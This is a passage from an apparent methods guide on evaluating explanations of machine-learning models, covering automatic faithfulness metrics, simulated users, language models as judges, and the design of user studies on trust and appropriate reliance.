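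The review classifies each group on three dimensions. One is contextuality, the five-level scale of how far a metric interferes with the model or its data. Another is the type of explanation the metric can score: feature attributions, concepts, examples, simpler models that imitate the original, or text. The choice of metrics depends heavily on the type of explanation. The review found 25 groups that apply to feature attributions, but only two that researchers had already used on text explanations, although it judged that another 15 could be adapted.

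The last dimension is the property that the metric measures. The review lists seven, which it calls desiderata. Parsimony means the explanation is brief, and plausibility means it matches human expectations. Coverage means every case gets an explanation. Fidelity, which is broader than agreement between outputs, means the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. Continuity means similar cases get similar explanations, and consistency means repeated runs on the same case give the same result. Efficiency means the method is fast and works with many models.

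The two frameworks agree most closely on continuity. VXAI's parsimony combines compactness with covariate complexity, and its plausibility covers coherence, contrastivity and most of context. Dembinsky and colleagues dropped composition and controllability, which they regard as matters of presentation that automatic metrics cannot measure. They also dropped confidence because they see a statement of certainty as extra information rather than a quality every explanation should have. These omissions make VXAI more convenient for automatic testing, but an evaluator who uses it alone could overlook something users need.

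Fidelity combines correctness and completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues argue that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it omits an important feature or includes an irrelevant one, and that the two faults are difficult to measure separately. But a designer may accept an omission to keep an explanation short and is unlikely to accept a false weight. In the worked example, both explanations are correct but only one is nearly complete, and a single fidelity score would not show that they differ in completeness.

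The frameworks also differ on consistency, the requirement that two models with the same outputs should have the same explanation. Nauta and colleagues include it, but Dembinsky and colleagues reject it because different models can reach the same answer by different reasoning. Rejecting it seems better for explanations of a model's inner workings, since a faithful method should give different explanations if the workings differ. But a method that looks only at inputs and outputs should give the same explanation for two models that behave identically.

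VXAI adds two properties, coverage and efficiency. Nauta and colleagues excluded running time because it doesn't directly affect the quality of an explanation. They included coverage only as one way to measure output-completeness, for instance by counting the cases to which at least one rule in a list applies.

Unlike Co-12, VXAI suggests which properties to prioritize. Dembinsky and colleagues put fidelity first because, without it, an explanation could be arbitrary. Consistency and continuity come next, followed by parsimony and plausibility, and finally coverage and efficiency. They say the order can change with the application. Nauta and colleagues report a similar proposal to get the content of explanations right first and only then adapt them to human readers.

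### Baselines, settings and software

A faithfulness score of 0.6 means little by itself. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, so they advise comparing scores with those of naive or random explanations. For incremental deletion, the usual baseline is a random order. In the worked example, deleting a, then b, then c lowers the output from 10 to 6, 3 and 1, while deleting features in random order lowers it on average to 7.5, 5 and 2.5. If the output falls no faster under a ranking than under a random order, the ranking contains no useful information about importance, however sensible it looks.

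The evaluator also has to decide what "deleting" a feature means. The calculation above sets it to zero, but many researchers replace it with its average value. Suppose a averages 1 and d averages 0. Replacing a with its average leaves the output at 10, while replacing d lowers it to 9, so d appears more important than a. Setting a feature to zero measures its whole contribution, while using the average measures how this case differs from a typical one. Either can be right, but the evaluator should choose before seeing which method scores best, and report the choice.

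This problem also affects real comparisons. In an example from the documentation of Quantus, a Python toolkit for evaluating explanations, the choice of what replaces deleted pixels influences how a faithfulness test ranks the methods. Metrics for the same property can also disagree, so *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), a study of whether explanations are worse for one gender than another, used four measures of faithfulness. When measures disagree, reporting only one can make a result look more certain than it is.

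Quantus is probably the easiest place for most evaluators to start. Its page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists more than 35 metrics and support for PyTorch and TensorFlow models. The latest version listed on the download tracker pepy.tech is 0.6.0, from July 2025. Pereira and colleagues compared Quantus with four other toolkits and counted 27 metrics in Quantus and no more than four in any of the others. Most of those other toolkits exist mainly to generate explanations rather than evaluate them.

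The toolkit contains no datasets, and it accepts only explanations in the form of a list of importance scores, which excludes rules and written explanations unless someone converts them. It was also designed with images in mind. To use one of its faithfulness metrics, Pereira and colleagues had to reformat each row of their tables so that the software would treat every feature as a pixel.

When an explanation scores badly in Quantus, users must work out for themselves whether the cause is the explanation method or the model's own behaviour. *XAI-Units* (2025) presents a toolkit that removes this ambiguity by testing feature attribution methods in a controlled setting, much as a programmer tests one function at a time. However, a method that succeeds under these conditions may still fail on a model that was not designed for testing.

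### How automatic scores mislead

Evaluators are often tempted to use whatever metric is easy, whether or not it tests the paper's claim. Counting an explanation's features requires no access to the model, and Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 papers that proposed measures of an explanation's size. Using a metric from an existing toolkit is also easier than writing one. A paper that claims to reveal a model's reasoning needs a test of correctness, which a feature count does not provide.

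A related mistake is to report a single property as if it were overall quality. Nauta and colleagues found that 73 of the papers that introduced an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively tested exactly one Co-12 property. That is roughly 40% of about 180 such papers, a total inferred from their percentages, and most of the papers tested only one or two. The figures end in 2020, and practice may have changed since.

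Measuring one property is never enough because a useless explanation can usually score well on it easily. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights the whole picture, which leaves nothing out but doesn't distinguish the important parts from the rest. Another of their examples is a method that names the same concept for every input. Its explanations are short and perfectly consistent and continuous, but they have little to do with how the model handles each case. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, notes more generally that it is trivial to generate an easily understandable explanation with no connection to the prediction.

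Before trusting a set of metrics, an evaluator can run it on a few deliberately useless explanations, such as a random ranking, a uniform heatmap and a constant answer. If any of these explanations scores as well as the method under test, the set needs another metric.

The single property evaluated in those 73 papers was often coherence. Coherence metrics compare an explanation with what people expect, for instance by measuring how much of a heatmap falls within the outline that annotators drew around an animal. Nauta and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow is correct but scores badly because the snow is outside the outline. A false heatmap that highlighted the animal would score well and hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

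Coherence scores can also be high by accident. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a heatmap that highlights the centre of every picture can match human annotations well. Researchers have also found that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the model. People who see an object's outline in such a heatmap may conclude that the model recognised the object. An edge detector is therefore a useful baseline for image explanations.

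The most popular group of metrics in VXAI, with 119 papers, compares explanations with a "ground truth", and the meaning of a match depends on where that ground truth comes from. A comparison with human annotations measures plausibility, while one with a ground truth from artificial data can measure faithfulness if the model has demonstrably learned the intended pattern.

Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a metric may stop being a reliable test once a method has optimised for it. For example, a method that looks for the smallest change to an application that would reverse a rejection will score well on the size of the change. The evaluator should then rely on other properties, such as whether the suggested change is realistic.

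### The condition that people come first

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that researchers should ideally validate a proxy before relying on it. This matters because, once researchers have settled on a formula, the rest of the work is optimisation. If shorter explanations don't actually benefit readers, a method that shortens them improves only the score.

The condition applies most directly to properties that stand in for human understanding, such as compactness and covariate complexity. It works differently for correctness, which is how faithfully an explanation describes the model. People can't judge this by looking, so researchers have to validate a correctness metric on models whose reasoning they already know. They would still need studies with people to claim that more correct explanations are more useful. Whether scores on existing metrics predict how people perform is an empirical question.

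Automatic metrics can still be useful before this validation exists. Nauta and colleagues cite a warning from research on human-computer interaction that user studies early in the design phase can stifle creative ideas or promote poor ones. At this stage, a developer can use the scores to discard versions that fail obvious checks, without claiming that the remaining versions are easier to understand.

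Validation can also improve a metric. A metric that only counts the words in a rule treats new concepts and repeated terms alike, but participants in the experiment with alien patients found new concepts harder. Giving new concepts more weight would make the metric better reflect what those participants found difficult, at least for rule-based explanations.

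## Checking whether automatic scores and simulated users predict human results

To validate a proxy metric, an evaluator applies several explanation methods to the same model and scores each method with the metric. Separate groups of people then do the same task, each group using one method's explanations, and another group does it with none. If the metric is a good proxy, the methods that score higher should also improve people's accuracy or speed more.

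Kendall's tau is a common way to compare the two rankings. It is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

Most studies compare only a few methods, so a metric can match the human ranking by luck. Three methods have six possible orders, so a useless metric will match the human ranking perfectly one time in six. With four methods the chance is one in 24, and with five it is one in 120. The human ranking is also uncertain, because different participants might have produced a different order. An evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by drawing a few thousand random samples of the participants, allowing repeats within each sample, and recalculating tau for each one. The spread of the values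 shows how much the result depends on who took part.

Another option is to compare individual explanations from a single method and check whether people do better with the higher-scoring ones. This gives far more data points, but it can't show which method is best.

### Predictive scores and heatmap scores

An early test of this kind used topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents. Each theme, or topic, is a list of words with probabilities, so a topic about cinema gives high probability to "film", "theater" and "director". Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words in documents held back from training. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the models that predicted best also had the topics that made most sense to people.

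"Reading Tea Leaves" (Chang et al., 2009) fitted three topic models (pLSI, LDA and CTM) to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. In the word intrusion task, online workers saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with one word from another topic and had to find the intruder. "Apple" is easy to spot among "dog, cat, horse, pig, cow", but an intruder is hard to find in a list with no theme. Eight workers did each task, and a topic's score was the share who found the intruder.

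CTM, which allows topics to be correlated, had the best predictive score in eight of Chang and colleagues' twelve comparisons. But its topics scored worst on the human task, and LDA's usually scored best. Chang and colleagues suggest that the task may have been harder for CTM because the intruding word could come from a topic closely related to the one being shown. Even so, predictive score would often have been a poor guide for choosing a model whose topics people would read.

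Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a similar check on heatmaps for image classifiers. They showed 320 lay participants a picture, the classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap from the attribution methods GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. Others saw either a heatmap from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, or three similar pictures from the training data.

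On everyday ImageNet images, participants without explanations were right 72.4% of the time. GradCAM users scored 72.6%, Extremal Perturbation users 73.9%, and users of a heatmap that ignored the classifier 72.1%. Participants shown similar pictures did best, at 76.1%. On a harder set of dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested three popular automatic scores, all of which compare a heatmap with a box a person drew around the object. The Pointing Game checks whether the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the box. Intersection over Union divides the area shared by the heatmap and the box by the total area they cover. The third score counts a heatmap as correct if that ratio exceeds one half. For 150 correctly classified pictures from each collection, they calculated the correlation between each heatmap's score and the accuracy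 of the people who saw it. The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM on ImageNet, so the score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For GradCAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both collections, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These figures are low partly because the ImageNet participants gave only about two answers for each combination of picture and explanation. Accuracy estimated from two answers is so noisy that it would hide part of any real correlation. The analysis also included only pictures the classifier got right, so it can't show whether better heatmaps help people catch the classifier's errors.

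The result also covers only plausibility metrics. Nguyen and colleagues did not test deletion scores, which aim to measure faithfulness, so their study does not show whether these scores predict human accuracy any better.

### Measuring which kinds of complexity slow readers

An evaluator can vary one property of an explanation and measure how much it affects people, instead of ranking finished methods. Lage and colleagues did this in the alien experiments, and evaluators could use their estimates to build a better proxy for reading time.

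Each newly defined concept added about six seconds to participants' answer times, each extra term in a rule's outcome about two, and each extra line of rules about one. Repeating a term had no significant effect. Length had a significant effect in only one of the two settings, recipes or medicines, and the paper's text and results table differ on which.

Participants were also faster when a condition was written out in full inside the rules than when it had its own name and definition, by about 13 seconds for medicines and 8 for recipes. This is a problem for metrics that count lines or words, because naming a repeated condition is a standard way to shorten a text. Suppose one rule set has ten lines, and another has five lines plus two lines that define new concepts. The second scores better on line count. By these estimates, its five fewer rules would save readers about five seconds, but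 its two concepts would add about twelve. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from separate experiments.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think complexity affected only the time taken because they had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. A proxy built from their estimates would therefore predict how long readers take, but not how many mistakes they make. The estimates also come from fairly capable readers, because only about 370 of the 900 people recruited met the criteria for the analysis, mostly by passing practice questions.

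### Simulated users

A simulated user is an algorithm that does the participant's task with the information the participant would see. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into SimEvals, a general procedure for choosing which explanations are worth testing on people.

The evaluator first defines the use case as a question with a correct answer. In one example, a model predicts the price of a piece of furniture from its height and length, and the question is whether the predicted price would rise if the piece were longer. The evaluator then generates many such questions and, for each, collects exactly what a participant would see: the measurements, the price and the explanation. Next, the evaluator trains an algorithm on questions with their answers, much as participants might do a practice round, and tests it on new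 ones. The algorithm's accuracy measures how much usable information the explanation carries for that kind of question. The evaluator repeats the process for each type of explanation and once without any.

Chen and colleagues ran the furniture task with both algorithms and people. They recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The algorithm's scores below are for 1,000 training questions.

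| Explanation shown | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM (a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature) | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME's weight for length shows which way the price moves as length changes, which is what the question asks. A positive SHAP value shows only that the item's present length raises the price, so a longer item could still be cheaper.

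LIME ranks first in both columns, but the other three conditions are in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is 0. The simulation still predicted the only significant differences among the people, which were between LIME and the other conditions. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to trust large gaps between simulated scores and ignore small ones. An evaluator who reports tau should also report which differences between the groups of people were significant.

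The algorithm also predicted human results well on two other tasks. In one, participants had to say whether someone had corrupted a model's training data by replacing missing ages with the average. The algorithm scored highest with SHAP and GAM, which tied, followed by LIME and then the model's prediction alone. People scored 67.4% with SHAP, 64.4% with GAM, 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with the prediction alone. The other task was forward simulation, for which Chen and colleagues used results from an earlier human experiment. Both the algorithm and people did best with LIME, then with a rule-based method called Anchors, then with no explanation. This comparison had only three conditions, and in the human experiment only LIME was significantly better than no explanation.

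Chen and colleagues also made the furniture task easier for people. In pilot studies, participants struggled with three or more features, so the final version had two. Many participants also misread a more detailed explanation of the importance scores, in an earlier set of instructions, as a strategy for answering. The instructions were not part of the algorithm's input, so its score could not have revealed this problem.

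Paying the 80 workers 2.50 dollars each cost only 200 dollars per task, so simulation saves more time than money. Simulation should be most valuable when the intended users are scarce, like the three fraud analysts in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues.

### The fraud-detection case

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran SimEvals on the transactions from that study, in which explanations had not improved the analysts' decisions. Each simulated user received each transaction's 112 features, the fraud model's score and, in three of the four conditions, an explanation listing the six most influential features. It trained on 1,000 transactions and then judged the 500 that the analysts had reviewed in that condition. The table shows the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, so lower is better. TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP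 are attribution methods for models built from decision trees.

| Condition | Fraud model alone | Simulated user | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| Score without explanation | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |

Neither the simulated users nor the analysts did significantly better with explanations than without them. Martin and colleagues present this agreement as initial evidence for SimEvals, but acknowledge that their sample gave them limited statistical power. This limitation is serious, since the 90% confidence interval for the simulated user without an explanation runs from 4.7% to 12.7%, which includes the results of all three simulated users with explanations. The simulated results could therefore match the analysts' only because the test was too small to detect a difference.

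The rankings are no better evidence, since Kendall's tau between the simulated users and the analysts is again 0. Martin and colleagues note that LIME came last in both columns, although the gap was not significant. But each condition used different transactions, and the fraud model alone also did worst on LIME's, so those transactions may have been harder.

Martin and colleagues also checked that the simulated users were not just copying the fraud model's score. The simulated user lost less revenue than the fraud model alone in every condition with an explanation, but it also did so without one, so the gain could have come from the transaction's details rather than the explanations. On individual transactions, the simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions no better than the fraud model's score did.

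The fraud case shows that SimEvals can run on real data, and there they did not wrongly predict that an explanation would help. It does not show that they can find an explanation useful to professionals. A stronger test would include at least one explanation known to help analysts and check whether the simulation picks it out.

Martin and colleagues removed the transaction's details and gave the simulated users only the score and the explanation. Losses barely changed for TreeInterpreter (7.2%) and rose somewhat for TreeSHAP (9.7%), but rose to 15.2% for LIME, which used only 31 of the 112 features across all the transactions. These results suggest a new experiment with analysts, who might work faster with a screen that shows much less but might not accept it.

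### Language models as judges

Simulated users have to be trained on examples with correct answers. A language model can instead read an explanation and rate it as a person would, without being trained for the task. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, compared such ratings with people's. They used a language model to write 18 types of explanation for film recommendations, varying the information it was given about the viewer and the recommender. Fourteen language models then rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six statements, such as "I am satisfied with the explanation". A group of 216 people rated a sample covering five of the types.

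Grok 4.1 Fast came closest to the human ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.409 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.446. Alpha measures agreement on the ratings themselves, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. But participants who saw the same type of explanation hardly agreed with one another either, with alpha never above 0.111, so there was no clear human consensus for a language model to match.

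Averaged over all the judges, the ratings of the five types look similar to people's. Both rank the same type last, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.4, but random orderings of five items agree at least that well about 24% of the time.

Some of the agreement also comes from shared mistakes. Both groups gave their lowest ratings to the only one of the five explanation types based on the recommender's reasoning, such as a genre shared with a film the viewer had watched. People's favourite came from a prompt that said only that the viewer watches films occasionally and doesn't know how the recommender works. The prompt included no viewing history or recommender reasoning, so the language model had to invent a connection between the viewer and the film. Both groups also gave higher ratings to longer explanations and to text that was harder to read. A language model that predicted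 these ratings perfectly would still rate fluent, invented explanations above a short, true one.

People and language models differed most when rating whether an explanation would help someone notice a wrong recommendation. People's answers tracked their other ratings, while the models' answers were largely independent of the other ratings they gave. The models may have been right to treat this question separately, since a convincing explanation doesn't necessarily make errors easier to see. We can't tell from this study, because nobody had to find an error.

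Wardatzky and colleagues recommend using large models, testing each rating question beforehand, and checking the facts separately. They see the method as a way to choose which explanations to show to people. The three proprietary judges were fast, inexpensive models from 2025. Stronger models may match people's ratings better, but they would still predict opinions rather than how well people do a task.

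### What a simulated user can rule out

If a capable algorithm does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little usable information for that task. Chen and colleagues found an example when they tried to detect mislabeled pictures in a model's training data. The algorithm was right more than 95% of the time when it was given a picture and the model's prediction, but only 50% to 65% of the time when it was given a picture and a heatmap, even after they tried different versions of the network. An evaluator who saw this result could drop the heatmaps before recruiting participants.

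This reasoning fails when readers have knowledge that the algorithm lacks. A simulated user trained on the pneumonia records would have treated the asthma rule as true and gained nothing from an explanation that exposed it, whereas a doctor would have recognised the danger. Chen and colleagues add that people still learn better than machines in many domains, and an algorithm may also fail because its designer chose the wrong kind of model.

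A good simulated score does not show that an explanation is faithful. The imaginary system that highlights words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong would score almost perfectly, because an algorithm could learn this pattern from a few examples. Chen and colleagues therefore advise checking faithfulness and stability separately.

A simulated user's success with an explanation does not show that people will use the information in it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, concludes that simulation cannot yet replace people, partly because cognitive biases affect their decisions. More complex explanations can help an algorithm but overwhelm a reader, and Martin and colleagues note that fraud analysts lack the time to examine every detail as a model would. Even in the simple furniture task, human scores varied widely, although the algorithm was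 almost perfect with LIME. Many of the 20 participants worked out how to use the numbers, but others never did, even though they had nothing else to attend to and received feedback on every practice answer.

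## Running a study with people on a simplified task

Tests with simulated users can show that an explanation contains usable information, but researchers need a study with people to find out whether people use it. The researcher has to choose a task, participants, conditions, measures and an analysis, in roughly that order. Later choices can't make up for mistakes in earlier ones. For example, if no group saw the model's output without an explanation, the researcher can't measure what the explanation added, whichever analysis they choose.

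### Choosing the task

In a forced choice, participants see two explanations of the same prediction and pick the better one. The researcher randomises which explanation appears on the left and reports how often each method wins, where 50% means no preference. This is the quickest task to prepare because it needs no correct answers. Doshi-Velez and Kim say it tests face validity, or whether an explanation looks reasonable. Researchers often mistakenly present the winner as the method people understand better. Many participants would probably prefer a heatmap that outlines the husky to one that highlights the snow, even though the classifier relied on the snow.

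In forward simulation, participants predict a model output that the researcher has hidden, so each prediction can be marked right or wrong. The score is evidence of understanding only if the test cases include enough of the model's mistakes. Suppose the model chooses between two answers and is right in 90 of 100 cases. A participant who ignores the explanations and solves every case correctly will match the model 90 times and seem to understand it very well. If the model were right in 50 of the cases and wrong in the other 50, the same participant would match it only 50 times. The explanation also must not reveal the output, for instance by naming the predicted class. Doshi-Velez and Kim count the word intrusion task as a version of forward simulation, since participants have to tell a topic model's true output from a corrupted one.

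In counterfactual simulation, participants say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output. This task suits explanations that people are supposed to act on, such as the reasons for a rejected loan. Marking the answers is harder, because several changes may work. The model from the earlier example scores an application as 4a + 3b + 2c + d, with every input equal to 1, and approves it at 5 or more. Removing a and b lowers the score to 3, and removing a and c lowers it to 4, so both reverse the approval. A marking scheme that lists only the first answer would wrongly fail participants who gave the second. Running each proposed change through the model to see whether the output flips is safer. Researchers should also limit how much participants may change, because replacing the whole application would reverse the decision without showing any understanding.

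### Participants and conditions

Most researchers recruit lay participants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers. The studies averaged about 309 participants. Samples this large help detect small effects, but not if the task requires knowledge participants lack, because people will then guess with or without an explanation. Practice questions with feedback can reveal this problem before the main study.

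Participants also need a reason to read the explanations. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people accept wrong advice less often when a correct answer is worth the effort. People are more careful about an email to their boss than about judging the mood of a tweet. Researchers can imitate these stakes by paying a bonus for correct answers, although a small bonus is a weak substitute for a professional's responsibility.

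When participants make decisions with a model's help, the control group should see the model's prediction without an explanation, as in the fraud study. In forward simulation, the prediction has to stay hidden, so the control group sees only the input. Another group can receive a random or irrelevant explanation as a placebo, to check whether any benefit comes from the explanation's content or just from seeing something that looks like an explanation.

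The researcher decides whether each person sees one condition or several. Showing everyone every condition lets the researcher compare each person's results across conditions, so the study needs fewer participants. But people may carry over what they learned from one type of explanation to the next, and a person who has just seen a detailed explanation may judge a plain one more harshly. Randomly assigning each person to a single condition avoids these effects but requires a larger sample.

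### What to measure

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) hypothesize that a good explanation satisfies users and improves their mental model of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Each of the four main types of measure covers one part of this chain of hypotheses.

| Measure | How researchers take it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
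| Satisfaction | Participants rate statements about the explanation | Whether they understood it |
| Mental model | Participants predict, describe or draw how the system works, or find errors in a description of it | Whether understanding changes their decisions |
| Trust | Participants rate statements about the system, ideally several times during the study | Whether the system deserves the trust |
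| Task performance | Researchers record accuracy, time and which errors participants catch | Why performance changed |

To measure satisfaction with an explanation, Hoffman and colleagues provide a scale of eight statements that participants rate from 1 to 5, including that the explanation has sufficient detail and that it is useful for their goals. They also provide a similar checklist for judging explanations before users see them. Researchers who did not create the explanations should fill it in.

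To validate the satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA-sponsored meeting of researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. They then dropped a statement about irrelevant details, which many people had found confusing, leaving eight. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different statements agree, was 0.86 for the scale. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. A high alpha doesn't show that the statements measure satisfaction, because answers to eight statements about something else could agree just as closely.

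A second test checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone directions. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote bad ones that were sparse and contained errors. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.08). The published F statistic of 0.455 doesn't fit that p-value but 4.55 would, so the decimal point may be misplaced. The average of 42.75 is also above 40, the highest possible total on the eight-statement scale, so the volunteers probably used a different version. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but their evidence supports the weaker claim that specialists consider the statements relevant and the answers are consistent. It does not show that the scale can distinguish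 between two reasonable explanations, which is what most evaluators need.

A later version of this work, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), cuts the scale to seven statements, removing the one about knowing when to trust the system. It also warns that people may feel satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is piecemeal or wrong.

### Finding out what people understood

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works. People often overestimate how well they understand complex systems, so asking them whether they understand one is a poor test. Hoffman and colleagues list methods that make participants demonstrate their understanding, such as predicting what the system will do, thinking aloud while using it, drawing a diagram of it, or looking for errors that the researcher has planted in a description of it.

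Prediction, or forward simulation, is the quickest method. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking participants how confident they are and why they made each prediction, because a participant may predict correctly from a wrong theory of how the model works. Reading and coding the written reasons takes time. Thinking aloud gives more detail but produces long transcripts, and interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's skill.

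The researcher can score a written description by breaking an expert's explanation into separate claims and counting how many the participant also makes. Hoffman and colleagues divide an explanation of cruise control into six claims, such as "the control unit calculates the car's speed". A participant who mentions three of them has a mental model that is 50% complete by this measure. The researcher should count false claims too, since someone could mention all six and also believe that the cruise control changes gear.

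The usual mistake is to rely on a single method to measure people's understanding. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew adequate diagrams were no better at predicting what would happen, and another in which people ran a simulated factory well despite misunderstanding it. They suggest giving the more laborious tasks, which reveal participants' mental models, to 10 or 12 representative people instead of the whole sample. If the quality of those people's mental models matches their performance, later studies can measure performance alone.

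### Trust scales and their validation

Most trust scales measure trust between people, so Hoffman and colleagues concentrate on those that measure trust in automation. One of the most widely used, by Jian and colleagues (2000), includes statements such as "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". Hoffman and colleagues find that four of its items seem to measure the same thing, and they object to an item about the system's "integrity" because nobody has explained what integrity would mean for a machine. They also describe a scale by Madsen and Gregor, with an alpha of 0.94, and one by Merritt, with alphas from 0.87 to 0.92, which was tested on people using a fictitious weapon detector to screen luggage.

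These scales give consistent answers, but that doesn't show that they measure trust in a modern AI system. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) notes that most studies of trust in AI do not report the quality of their questionnaires. It describes a preregistered online experiment to test the scale by Jian and colleagues, which had not been thoroughly tested in an AI setting. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) reports on a questionnaire designed for explanations. Its developers revised it after a pilot, analysed how the items related to one another, compared the answers with quantitative metrics, and judged it valid and reliable. An evaluator should prefer a scale with this kind of evidence to a few new questions, and avoid rewording its items, since the evidence applies to the original wording.

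Most researchers measure trust only once, at the end of the study. Hoffman and colleagues recommend repeating a few items during the study because trust can drop sharply after a surprising error and recover slowly. A single final rating might not show either change.

### Why more trust is not the goal

A good explanation can lower trust, for example by showing an auditor that a system discriminates, so a higher trust score is not always better. Trust is also a general attitude to a system, while the system's advice can be right in one case and wrong in another. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they distrust.

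Ratings and behaviour are related, but not closely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence more gave lower ratings, so a designer aiming for high ratings might discourage people from checking the evidence.

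A better target is appropriate reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition but adds that researchers have not settled on one. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they examined only compared the final decision with the advice. Under this approach, a person who gives the same wrong answer as the model has over-relied on it, even if they reached that answer before seeing any advice.

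To tell the two apart, researchers need the person's own first answer. In the two-step procedure, participants answer alone, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure, or a longer version of it, in 20 of the 22 studies. But many real tools show their advice immediately. People who have already committed to an answer may resist advice more than people who haven't, so the results may not carry over to such tools.

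### Two ratios for appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that use a person's answers before and after seeing the model's advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. Relative AI reliance measures how often the person switches to the correct answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often the person keeps their answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both.

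Suppose participants choose between two answers and initially disagree with the model in 50 cases. The model is right in 30 and the participant in 20. One group sees the model's advice alone, and another sees the advice with explanations.

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the model was right (relative AI reliance) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
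| Held firm when the model was wrong (relative self-reliance) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct final answers | 26 of 50 (52%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Switched to the model's answer, right or wrong | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The explanations made people more likely to follow the model's advice, but no better at recognising when it was good. As the last row shows, people without explanations switched 60% of the time whether the model was right (18 of 30) or wrong (12 of 20). With explanations, they switched 80% of the time in both situations (24 of 30 and 16 of 20). Correct answers rose from 26 to 28, so reporting only accuracy would make the explanations look helpful, even though people rejected bad advice half as often.

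Accuracy rose only because the model happened to be right in most of the disagreements. If it had been right in 20 and wrong in 30, the same switching rates would have given 24 correct answers without explanations and 22 with them. Participants who accepted all the advice in the original example would have got 30 right, more than either group did.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) interprets the framework as defining appropriate reliance only when there is complementary performance. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, describes complementary performance as a human-AI team outperforming both the human and the AI alone. Neither group in the example meets this condition, so under this interpretation the word "appropriate" doesn't apply to their reliance. The two ratios are still worth reporting when a team falls short, because they show which kind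 of mistake people make.

How serious each mistake is also matters. Explanations led people to correct six more of their own errors but also to accept four more of the model's. If accepting a bad recommendation is more than one and a half times as harmful as missing a good one, the explanations did more harm than good. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly evaluates reliance by its payoff instead of by how often people accept advice.

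The pattern in the example is realistic. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from language models. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, but the difference was not significant. Explanations did not have a detectably different effect on whether people followed correct or incorrect advice, so the overall gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

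### Planning for enough cases

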